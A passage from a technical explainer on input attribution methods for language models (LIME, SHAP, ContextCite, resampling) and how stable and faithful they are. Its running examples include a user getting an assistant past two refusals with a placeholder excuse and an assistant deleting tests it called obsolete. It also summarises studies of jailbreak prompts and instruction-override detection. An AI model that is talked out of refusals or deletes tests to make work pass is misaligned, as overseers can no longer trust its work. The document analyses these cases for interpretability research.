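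Macar and colleagues also measured how a hint can influence a model's answer through the model's own earlier text. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint had raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points, they chose one reasoning text that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the text off after each sentence, placed each shortened version after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

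The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the text was transplanted, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint was no longer in the context, so its influence must have come through the reasoning it had helped to produce. Part of the rise comes from selecting texts that end in the hinted answer, since any reasoning favours its final answer more strongly as it nears its conclusion. Isolating the hint's contribution would also require transplanting unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer.

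A sentence near the outcome can look more important than it is. In another example from the paper, Qwen3-8B assessed job applications, and the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time. But its causal effect was tiny, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

Resampling each sentence of a 50-sentence text 100 times takes 5,000 continuations. For the job applications, Macar and colleagues used 500 reasoning texts for each version of an application, with only one continuation from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. The averages show which kinds of sentence tend to matter, but one continuation per sentence is too noisy to explain a particular transcript.

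### When a chance draw decides

Some changes have no complete explanation in the text, because they depend on which token the software happened to sample. In a variation on the landlord case, suppose resampling gives a probability of agreement of 0.02 after the assistant's second refusal and 0.40 after the placeholder message. The software then samples "Sure" as the first word of the reply, and the probability rises to 0.97.

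In log-odds, the message accounts for a rise of 3.5 and the draw for a further 3.9. SHAP can divide the 3.5 among the message's sentences. Nothing in the context explains why the draw produced "Sure" rather than "Sorry", because the model's probabilities before the draw were the same either way. An accurate account of the incident is that the message raised the chance of agreement from 2% to 40% and this reply fell within the 40%. The assistant will refuse in 60% of reruns with the same message, so a single refusal doesn't refute the attribution.

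The same can happen in earlier turns. In the coding case, the assistant might have written its sentence about obsolete tests 30% of the time, whatever the user had said. The deletion in turn 5 would then depend on random sampling in turn 3, and no instruction from the user would explain it.

Recursive tracing can make earlier tokens look responsible for a sentence they barely affected. CAGE rescales each row of scores to sum to 1, so it divides all of the sentence's influence among earlier tokens even if each had almost no effect. Before blaming the instruction for a sentence in the turn 3 reply, the analyst should sample that reply many times with and without the instruction. If the sentence appears about equally often in both sets, the instruction didn't cause it. If it also appears equally often when the analyst changes the other messages, the trace should stop at the assistant's own sentence.

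## Why the scores vary from run to run

An analyst who repeats an attribution on the landlord conversation will usually get different scores, although the model and the transcript are the same. If the placeholder sentence ranks first in one run and third in the next, neither ranking is much use to a developer. Some of the variation is random and shrinks with more computation. The rest comes from the analyst's choices, and repeating the run doesn't reveal it because each run uses the same choices.

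### Random choice of altered copies

LIME and the sampled versions of SHAP score a random selection of altered copies, and each run draws a different selection. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a classifier of 500 decision trees on breast cancer records, then used LIME 100 times to pick the five most important features for one record, with 1,000 new copies each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order also changed. The Lasso adds to the variation because, when two features have nearly equal effects and only one can be selected, small chance differences in the copies determine which one it is.

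Their remedy adds a statistical test each time the Lasso is about to select a feature. The test compares the two leading candidates and estimates whether the same one would win with fresh copies. If the answer is uncertain, S-LIME increases the number of copies from n to

n′ = n × (1.645 / z)²,

where z is the gap between the candidates divided by the error expected in a repeat run, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a reversal. If the gap is as large as the error, 2.7 times as many copies are enough. If it is a tenth as large, S-LIME needs about 270 times as many. When two features are equally important, no number of copies will separate them, so the method needs an upper limit.

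LIME explanations of text classifiers show the same instability. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) compared explanations made with 1,000 to 7,000 altered copies of a text against one made with the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for tweets, 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms and 71.5% for film reviews, which were the longest texts at about 230 words. With fewer than 4,000 copies of a review, small changes in the number of copies produced very different explanations.

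The result for tweets is surprising. A tweet in that dataset has 11 words on average, so there are only about 2,000 ways to delete some of them, and 5,000 copies should cover most of these. The remaining variation probably comes from words with scores near zero, whose ranks change easily. Words with large effects can be very stable. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on a post that a classifier had to assign to an electronics or cryptography newsgroup. LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time.

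There is little direct evidence for generative models. Dehghani and colleagues ran their version of LIME ten times on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", with 64 altered prompts per run. The standard deviation of the token scores was only 0.0046 for GPT-3.5, higher for Claude 2.1 and highest for Llama 3.1. A six-word prompt has only 64 possible sets of remaining words, so 64 altered prompts can cover much of the range, but they would cover almost none of the roughly one billion sets for a 30-word window. The test also can't separate noise in the choice of altered prompts from noise in the models' replies.

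The simplest remedy is to merge tokens until the window has about ten units and then score every coalition (1,024 for ten units), so that no copies are chosen at random. For larger windows, the analyst can keep doubling the number of copies until the order of the top-ranked units stops changing.

### Random decoding

If the behaviour score comes from sampled replies, the same altered text gets a different score each time. If the model agrees half the time, the standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.5 × 0.5 / S), where S is the number of sampled replies. A unit's effect is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is larger by a factor of √2.

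| Continuations per coalition | Error of one estimate | Error of a difference | Replies for leave-one-out on 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 630 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2,100 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 4,200 |
| 800 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 16,800 |

With 30 continuations, a unit that changes the probability of agreement by 0.10 cannot be told apart from one that has no effect. Even with 200, that change is only two standard errors from zero.

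This noise is worst around a change point. Well before the change, nearly every reply is a refusal, and well after it nearly every reply agrees, so a few samples give a stable estimate. Near the change, removing a sentence or two often leaves the model close to even odds, where an estimated probability has the largest error. The problem is most severe for tools that use only one reply per coalition. If the probability of agreement is 0.05, two replies to the same text show different behaviour about 10% of the time, compared with half the time at 0.5.

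On the log-odds scale, the error is smallest at a probability of 0.5. With 30 replies, it is about 0.37 there and 0.84 at a probability of 0.05. The coalitions that bring back the old behaviour almost completely therefore have the noisiest scores.

Choosing the change point adds another error. Suppose the analyst resamples at 100 positions with 30 continuations each, and the true probability is 0.5 throughout. The largest difference between neighbouring positions will still typically be about 0.3, because it is the largest of many noisy differences. The analyst should therefore measure both sides of the jump again with new continuations before explaining it. If the second difference is much smaller, the first was an overestimate, and an attribution based on the original continuations would divide a change that is partly noise among the tokens.

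Shapley values reduce decoding noise because they average over many coalitions. If the scores of all 1,024 coalitions of ten units each have an independent error of size s, each Shapley value has an error of about 0.22s, compared with 1.41s for leave-one-out. But the Shapley calculation takes 93 times as many replies. About 86% of each Shapley value's variance comes from four coalitions: the empty window, the full window, the unit on its own, and everything except the unit.

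With ten units, there are 22 coalitions of these kinds. Sampling each of them 1,000 times, and each of the others 100 times, raises the total from 102,400 replies to 122,200 and cuts the error of every value by about half.

Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but it makes the output change abruptly. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.51 to 0.49, the reply reverses, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.52 changes nothing. Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee identical output. *LAMP* (2025), which fits simple models to language models' stated reasons, cites earlier measurements in which outputs varied even with the same input and decoding settings.

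Scores based on teacher forcing or on the log-odds of the reply's first words require no sampling, but they measure particular wordings. Reusing one stored reply per coalition, as llmSHAP does, makes the scores repeatable but does not remove the sampling error.

### Settings

Kernel width, the division into units, the window and the removal rule can each change a ranking without any randomness. Zhang, Song and colleagues showed the effect of width on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the cases using the first three features, and different features decided the label in each branch. With its default sampling width, LIME mostly selected the features that split the cases. When they reduced the width to a tenth for a case in one branch, LIME found the three features that mattered there. Both results describe the model correctly, the first over a wide range of inputs and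 the second close to a single case.

Splitting the text into different units can have a similar effect. Suppose the landlord message has a third sentence, "The application closes tonight", which always adds 2.5 to the log-odds of agreement. Either of the other two sentences, "It's only a placeholder" and "She will replace it with her own", adds 6, but both together also add only 6. With whole sentences as units, the Shapley values are 3 for each of these two sentences and 2.5 for the deadline, so the deadline ranks last. If the analyst splits the placeholder sentence into two halves that work only together, each half gets 1, the other sentence gets 4 and the deadline stays at 2.5, so the deadline ranks second.

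The analyst can test most of these choices without running the model again. If the analyst has scored all 1,024 coalitions of ten small units, those scores also give the results for larger units, because removing a sentence is the same as removing all its parts. The results for a narrower window come from the coalitions in which every unit outside the window is present. Changing the kernel width only requires refitting the surrogate. A new removal rule, however, requires a new score for almost every coalition, so trying a second rule nearly doubles the computation.

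If a sentence ranks high under deletion and low under neutral replacement, the analyst should report both results instead of averaging them. The analyst should also choose the units and other main settings before seeing any scores. Otherwise it is easy to keep changing them until the expected sentence ranks first.

### Rewordings that reorder the explanation

A stable explanation should stay the same when rewording the input doesn't change the model's output. Several research groups have searched for rewordings that change the explanation but not the output, all in classifiers much smaller than today's chatbots.

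Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, replaced words with near-synonyms, starting with those whose removal most affected the prediction. They kept only versions with the same predicted label and, among those, chose the one whose explanation differed most from the original explanation. The rank correlation between the original and new explanations fell by more than 20% after they changed fewer than 10% of the words.

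A classifier can give two inputs the same label with very different confidence. In one of their examples, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the classifier's confidence that the review is negative falls from 0.98 to 0.57 (from 3.9 to 0.3 in log-odds), so an accurate explanation should change too. The first replacement, "exasperating" for "tedious", shifted the explanation considerably while leaving the confidence at 0.97, but it also replaced the word that carried most of the meaning.

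Burger, Chen and Le raised this second objection and also argued that the earlier study had run LIME with only 500 copies, so part of the apparent damage was sampling noise. Their own search left the most important words alone and used enough copies to keep the explanations fairly stable. In one description of a skin condition, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh in importance.

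Some of the change happens without any rewording. For film reviews and the DistilBERT classifier, 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five when LIME was run again on the same text, compared with 75% after rewording. The top words moved about twice as far in the ranking after rewording as in a plain repeat, so rewording does have an effect, but the 75% figure alone exaggerates it. The search for rewordings was also allowed to change at least three words in any text, which is over a quarter of an average tweet.

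Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, looked for the fewest word replacements that would change an explanation by a given amount. Sometimes one was enough, as when replacing "really" with "truly" in a patient's description lowered the similarity of the explanations to 49%. That figure can describe a small difference, because the measure used in that example, rank-biased overlap, gives the most weight to agreement near the top of the ranking. At the setting they chose, swapping only the top two words in the ranking lowers it to just under 50%.

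Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. In a tweet about dogs, changing "play tennis" to "toy tennis" raised the score of "tennis" from 0.04 to 3.04 and moved the word from seventh place to first. The new phrase is ungrammatical, which may have contributed to the increase.

How similar two explanations appear depends heavily on the measure used. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared the explanations of two texts that differed only in "lots" for "lot" and "puked" for "vomit". Nine similarity measures gave scores ranging from 0.10 to 0.90. The Jaccard index, the share of words that two lists have in common, treats "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated. The paper also tested attacks that reworded texts to bring the similarity of their explanations down to 50% or less. Giving partial credit for synonyms cut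 the success rate of these attacks under the Jaccard index from 88% to zero on tweets and from 98% to 8% on symptom descriptions.

That reply shows that some earlier results overstated the instability, but it doesn't show that the explanations are stable. The researchers rescored rewordings from a search that used the unweighted measures. A search that used the synonym-weighted measure might find other rewordings.

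Nearly every attack counted as a success under the paper's version of Kendall's tau. Its formula counts the positions at which two lists differ, whereas the standard definition compares the order of pairs. If the last word of a six-word list moves to the top, all six positions change, although only 5 of the 15 pairs of words have reversed their order. Analysts who want to use rank correlation should use the standard version.

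*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms lowered the similarity of SHAP explanations by 11–14% for the BERT classifier. This is weak evidence about the effect of rewording, because the study compared different texts with the same label instead of comparing each text with its own paraphrase. The similarity was already low before the replacement, at 0.11 to 0.18, where identical explanations score 1.

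The analyst can write roughly five paraphrases of the window and keep those that leave the log-odds of agreement unchanged within sampling error. Sentences are better units than tokens here, because each sentence has a counterpart in every version. Each paraphrase needs a full attribution, so using five takes six times as much computation in total. If the placeholder excuse ranks high in every version, its meaning probably matters, but if it ranks high in only one, the score may depend on that wording. Apart from Sakib and colleagues, the researchers searched for the worst case, and ordinary paraphrases will usually change the scores less.

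### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can rank the same units differently even when every coalition score is exact. In the message with two interchangeable excuses and a deadline, leave-one-out gives 2.5 to the deadline and 0 to each excuse, so the deadline ranks first. It ranks last by Shapley value, because Shapley values also include the versions of the message in which one excuse is missing and the other is decisive.

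Adding copies and replies will bring two methods closer together if they disagree because of random error, but the gap will remain if they disagree because units replace or depend on each other. The analyst can calculate leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and surrogate coefficients from the same stored coalition scores, so comparing them needs no extra model runs.

There is little evidence about how often attribution methods disagree on a language model's replies, and the closest comes from tabular data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the data and records how much worse the model performs. They retrained a model on breast cancer data many times and found that the order of two features reversed in more than 10% of comparisons for 41% of feature pairs under SHAP and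 91% under permutation importance. They note that 97% of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, but the figure would be about 91% by chance alone. The results show that permutation importance varied more than SHAP between models, but not how often the two methods gave different answers for the same model.

### The impossibility theorem

The main result of *The Attribution Impossibility* is a theorem about features that carry nearly the same information. It considers three properties of a ranking:

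- A *faithful* ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- A *stable* ranking stays the same when a new training run produces a different model.
- A *complete* ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce models that rely on two features in opposite orders. Suppose one model relies more on feature A and another more on feature B. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say A above B. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, but a faithful ranking of the second model must put B first.

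Correlated features often swap places in importance rankings for tabular data. Across 50 models trained on the breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that swapped more than 10% of the time. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause a swap. In a set of 32,581 loans, three correlated pairs clearly differed in importance, and none swapped.

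The two excuses in the landlord message resemble such a pair because either can stand in for the other, but the theorem doesn't explain why the scores vary from run to run. The proof relies on two models that disagree, and the analyst is explaining one model with fixed weights. Caraker and colleagues list a training procedure that can yield only one model as an exception. For a fixed model and a fixed score, exact Shapley values already give a faithful ranking, which is complete unless two values are equal.

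In a control experiment comparing the two kinds of variation, they trained a single small neural network on the breast cancer data and applied KernelSHAP 20 times, each time drawing new background examples, the real records whose values stand in for removed features. With 50 background examples, 11% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, and with 200, only 4% did. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% did. The two tumour measurements changed order in 40% of comparisons between networks but never within the single one.

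The theorem matters when someone generalizes from one model to others. An analyst may find that an assistant relied more on the placeholder excuse than on the promise to replace the letter. After the provider updates the model, that order may no longer hold, even if the assistant still agrees just as often. Likewise, a claim based on one model may not hold for chatbots in general.

The size of this effect in language models is uncertain. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT five times with different random seeds and ranked the words of test sentences by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, including "not" and "bad". They call the result preliminary because attention weights aren't SHAP values and the theorem doesn't formally cover them. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) reports almost perfect stability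 across retrained models on a simple task in which one word decided the label. Stability fell slightly when the researchers shuffled the words of the training sentences.

To get stable rankings, Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when the average can't separate two features. Retraining a large chatbot 25 times to explain one conversation is impractical, and the average would describe the training procedure instead of the model that wrote the reply. Reporting ties is still useful with a single model.

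### A reporting routine

A single attribution doesn't show how large its error is, so the analyst should repeat the whole calculation about ten times, with new copies and new replies. If that takes too much computation, the analyst can resample the stored replies for each coalition with replacement and recalculate the scores. Several hundred recalculations give an interval for each unit without more model runs. These intervals capture decoding noise but not the effect of the settings.

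To find out where extra computation will help most, the analyst can repeat the analysis with the same perturbed copies of the prompt and new replies, and then with new copies and the stored replies. If the scores vary more in the first test, sampling more replies per copy will help more. If they vary more in the second, using more copies will.

Intervals for single units aren't enough to rank them. Suppose that in ten runs the placeholder excuse averages 3.3, the promise to replace the letter 2.5, and a closing "Thanks!" 0.2, and that the scores of the first two each have a standard deviation of about 1.0. Because SHAP scores must add up to the same total change, a run that overestimates one of these two excuses will usually underestimate the other. Caraker and colleagues calculate that when two scores have a fixed total, the variance of their difference is twice what it would be if they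 were independent. The standard deviation of the difference is then about 2.0 instead of 1.4.

The analyst should therefore calculate the difference within each run and test its average:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the difference / √runs)

For the difference between the two excuses, t = 0.8 / (2.0 / √10) = 1.3. With ten runs, t has to exceed about 2.3 for a difference to be significant at the 5% level, so the excuses tie for first place. If the true difference is 0.8, separating them would take about 25 runs. "Thanks!" is 2.3 below the second excuse, with a standard deviation of about 1.0, so t is about 7 and it clearly ranks last. A window of ten units has 45 pairs, and about two of them would pass this test by chance if all the units had the same effect, so a stricter threshold is sensible there.

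*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* measures agreement across the whole ranking by correlating each explanation with the average of all the others, then averaging these correlations. This measure works equally well for repeated runs on one model. Its value can be high even when the top units are tied, so the report should also give the share of runs in which each leading unit came first.

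The report should state the model version, date, temperature, units, window, removal rule, and numbers of copies and replies. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the total for a group of interchangeable features and saying that their order is unreliable. For the landlord case, the entry could read: "The two excuses together account for 5.8 of the 6.0 rise in log-odds. Their order changed between runs, so we report them as tied."

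## Testing whether the highlighted tokens matter

A ranking can be the same in every run and still put the wrong sentences first, because every run removes text by the same rule. Faithfulness is how closely the scores match what happens when the input changes, so testing it requires changing the input again and measuring the model's behaviour.

### Measures of faithfulness

Most tests remove or add units in order of score. A *deletion curve* shows the probability of the behaviour as the tester removes units from highest score to lowest. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a small area under it is better. An *insertion curve* starts with every unit removed and adds them back in the same order, so a large area is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in probability after removing the top few units. *Sufficiency* is the fall after removing everything except the top few, so a low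 value is better.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two measures. The *top-k log-probability drop* is comprehensiveness on a log scale, for a fixed reply. The *linear datamodeling score* tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. To compute it, they removed random sets of units, added up the scores of the remaining units, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities.

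The best-scoring ranking of a message's sentences can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose that, in the earlier landlord message, the log-odds of agreeing are −5.5 without the deadline or either excuse. The deadline adds 2.5, and one excuse or both together add 6, so leave-one-out ranks the deadline first and Shapley values rank the excuses first.

| Measure | Better if | Deadline first | Excuses first |
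|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top sentence | Higher | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | Higher | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Sufficiency, top sentence | Lower | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Area under deletion curve | Lower | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Area under insertion curve | Higher | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Linear datamodeling score | Higher | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Comprehensiveness for one sentence is better when the deadline is ranked first, because if one excuse is removed, the other makes up for its loss. Sufficiency is better when an excuse is ranked first, because one excuse alone makes agreement more likely than not. A developer who can change only one sentence should look at comprehensiveness for one sentence, even though the ranking with the excuses first is better on the other five measures.

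A tester can also plant a cause in the text and check whether the method ranks it first. If a text contains g planted words, *precision* is the share of the g highest-scoring words that are planted. The planted words are a known correct answer only if the model uses them, so the tester has to confirm that the behaviour appears with them and disappears without them.

### Tests that share the method's choices

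A deletion test usually removes units by the same rule as the attribution method, which gives the method an advantage. No method can beat leave-one-out on the first step of such a test, because leave-one-out ranks units by what that step measures. The test also repeats the method's mistakes. If deleting "placeholder" leaves "It's only a.", the test measures the same fall in log-odds as the attribution did, and this looks like confirmation even though some of the fall comes from the broken grammar. Replacing the word with a neutral one would be a more independent test.

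The test result also depends on the behaviour score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained summaries with several scores and tested each explanation with three of them. In most comparisons, the best explanation used the same score as the test. Explanations based on the model's own log-probabilities did well under all three, so the researchers recommend them when the probabilities are available.

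Comparing an attribution method with a random ranking shows how much of its score comes from damage to the text. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested small *decision models*, which assign a probability to each of a few allowed answers instead of writing text. On one task, deleting randomly chosen words gave a comprehensiveness of 0.195, and replacing them with a mask symbol gave 0.297. The best attribution method scored 0.664 with deletion and 0.598 with masking, so its lead over random choice shrank from 0.47 to 0.30. The mask symbol lowers the probability whichever words it hides, and without a random ranking that loss would count toward the method's score.

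### Tests on summaries and answers

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their MExGen methods with PartitionSHAP on summaries of 100 articles from each of two news datasets and on 200 questions about short passages. In each text, they removed the units with the highest score per token, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the behaviour score fell. The table shows the area under the curve of these drops, so higher is better. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

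| Task and model | C-LIME | Local Shapley | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSum summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD answers, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

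C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, by a wide margin on DistilBart, a 306-million-parameter model, and by 3% to 7% in the other rows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe C-LIME as the best method throughout, although Local Shapley beat it in one row and tied with it in another. Even leave-one-out beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five rows.

The comparison between C-LIME and Captum's version of LIME covers only the XSum summaries from DistilBart, because Flan-UL2 was available only through a service that returned no probabilities and Captum didn't support Flan-T5-Large. C-LIME did better on these summaries, with both methods using the same units and about the same number of model runs. LIME normally uses thousands of altered copies of the input, so this result doesn't show how Captum's LIME would do with more copies than it had here.

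The researchers also showed explanations of ten summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. The practitioners judged C-LIME more faithful than Local Shapley (p = 0.011), but their judgments of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). They preferred explanations based on BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, whereas the automated tests had favoured those based on log-probabilities. For C-LIME, 55% judged the BERTScore version more faithful and 35% the log-probability version.

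Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that an analyst may sometimes lose nothing by having only the model's text. The study doesn't support this, because practitioners can judge whether highlighted words look relevant but can't see which words the model used. In the published version of the paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen was also more faithful than explanations that language models wrote themselves.

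Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summarization. For each sentence of a response, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences of the context. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, the model's average attention, gradients (how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in each token's vector) and similarity of meaning. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

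ContextCite also had high linear datamodeling scores, but this test suits it particularly well because its surrogate learns from copies of the context with random sentences deleted. The test measures how well the surrogate predicts the effect of other random deletions on the model's output.

In a further experiment, Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers, once with the whole context and once with only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest. Its judgments were substantially more accurate with only those sentences. This shows that the selected sentences contain relevant information, but not that they caused the model's answer.

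### Planted rules in small decision models

Decision models suit attribution because each altered text takes one run and there is no question of how to score a reply. Delaunay also found that identical requests gave identical results, so there is no sampling noise. Delaunay compared leave-one-out, LIME, ordinary KernelSHAP and KernelSHAP on log-odds, using 100 inputs and a 0.8-billion-parameter model. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another and judging how urgently an emergency patient needs care. This table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

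| Task and form of answer | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, three options | 0.320 | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.510 |
| Inference, true or false | 0.511 | 0.399 | 0.359 | 0.455 | 0.666 |
| Triage, three options | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.130 | 0.561 |
| Triage, true or false | 0.328 | 0.194 | 0.211 | 0.180 | 0.643 |

LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP beat leave-one-out and the random ranking in every row, but none of the three was best in all of them. On insertion curves, leave-one-out beat all three on the inference task. It also agreed best with human annotators, who had highlighted about 58–59% of its top words on that task, compared with 53–57% for the two versions of KernelSHAP and 22% for random choice. A word that people find important isn't necessarily one the model used, so agreement with annotators is weaker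 evidence than a change in the output.

The planted rules give clearer evidence. Delaunay added an instruction to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained a code word such as "velvet". Some rules applied if the note contained either of two words, any of three words, or both of two words. The table shows precision, pooled over four models, for the cases in which a model obeyed the rule.

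| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Either of two words | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any of three words | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both words | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Leave-one-out misses interchangeable causes, as expected from the theory, while KernelSHAP finds them. LIME did worse than leave-one-out with three interchangeable words. The samples are small, with 22 to 28 evaluations per row. Delaunay describes the samples as all the cases in which a model obeyed the rule, but the reported obedience rates imply several times as many, so the table probably covers a subset.

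Delaunay also measured interactions between pairs of words, which show whether the words are interchangeable or both necessary. With two interchangeable words, the method identified the words and the type of rule in 100% of cases using log-odds and 82% using probabilities. With three, the rates were 89% and 57%. When both words were necessary, probabilities did slightly better, at 100% against 92%. Log-odds turn small fluctuations in probabilities close to zero into large differences.

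On real attacks, all methods did worse. Delaunay asked a 9-billion-parameter model to detect messages that try to override a chatbot's instructions, then checked whether the top words were typical attack words such as "ignore" and "previous". Precision was 0.33 for leave-one-out, 0.23 for KernelSHAP on log-odds and 0.09 for ordinary KernelSHAP. The model may have relied on other words, so the low figures don't necessarily mean the methods failed. ContextCite ranked hidden instructions first in most successful attacks, but it scored whole sentences, which is easier than picking out exact words.

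### Editing prompts with attributions

If the top-ranked word matters, changing it should change the behaviour. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) tested this in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* with ConceptX, which scores only words with substantial meaning, such as nouns and verbs, and can replace them with neutral alternatives instead of deleting them.

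One test used 1,113 prompts designed to get harmful replies from Mistral-7B. The researchers removed the word each method ranked highest, sent the edited prompt to Mistral-7B, and had another model judge the reply.

| Change to the prompt | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Remove a random word | 38.3% |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 32.8% |
| Remove TokenSHAP's top word | 31.2% |
| Remove ConceptX's top word (best version) | 24.2% |
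| Remove the word that GPT-4o mini blames | 23.3% |
| Add a reminder to behave responsibly | 22.3% |

Removing ConceptX's top word lowered the rate by 22 percentage points, but removing a random word lowered it by 8 and paraphrasing the prompt lowered it by more than 13. Much of the effect therefore comes from changing the prompt at all. ConceptX chooses only among meaningful words, whereas random removal can pick words like "the", so removing random meaningful words would be a fairer control.

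Amara and colleagues observe that harmful intent usually appears in nouns such as "drug". Removing such a noun changes what the user asks for, so it lowers the rate of harmful replies without showing which part of the prompt got past the model's safeguards. The landlord case has the same problem because deleting the request for a letter would prevent the letter.

A second test removed the word each method ranked highest from film reviews and measured how much the predicted sentiment changed. On Gemma-3-4B, the change was 0.33 for TokenSHAP, between 0.19 and 0.30 for the versions of ConceptX, and 0.13 for random words. But a separate classifier predicted the sentiment of the edited reviews, so the test shows whether a word expresses sentiment, not whether Gemma relied on it. Asking GPT-4o mini to pick the word produced the largest change, 0.417. The figure was the same for Mistral-7B, as expected,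 since the test barely involves the explained model.

### SHAP on a model's internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to the features of a *sparse autoencoder* rather than to input tokens. A sparse autoencoder represents a language model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained classifiers to predict a film review's sentiment from such features in GPT-2 Small, and used SHAP to score the features' influence on the classifiers. They then changed features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

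Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26–0.28 with the size of the measured effects. For the direction of the effects, the correlation was −0.05 for one classifier and −0.16 for the other, neither distinguishable from zero. These figures use scores averaged over many reviews. Scores for single reviews did better on direction, but their correlations were still only about 0.1.

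The weak results may not apply to input token attribution, because SHAP explained the classifiers and the test intervened on GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier predict the sentiment without affecting GPT-2's next word. In the landlord case, however, the analyst scores and tests the same model.

For one of the classifiers, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects, so agreement between methods can't replace a test. The researchers also edited 100 sentences so that they knew the source of the change. SHAP identified the affected features well when the edits added sentiment (0.79, where 0.5 is chance) but not when they deleted it (0.52), possibly because deletion spreads small changes over many features.

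### Harmless rewordings as a control

An edit meant to test one factor also changes the wording, and language models react to wording too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference is too small to show that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

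The control has to match the size of the edit. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a paraphrase that changed 5% of the tokens reversed 6% of the answers, and one that changed 60% reversed 14%. They therefore compared each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of tokens. They used this control to repeat an earlier study of how two Llama models respond to changes of gender and style in medical notes. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for the smaller model and an exaggerated writing style.

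Repeating the same prompt many times is too weak a control, because an edit can have a repeatable effect that has nothing to do with its meaning. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had an effect larger than the random variation between replies, but only 2 of these 14 also had a larger effect than the paraphrases did.

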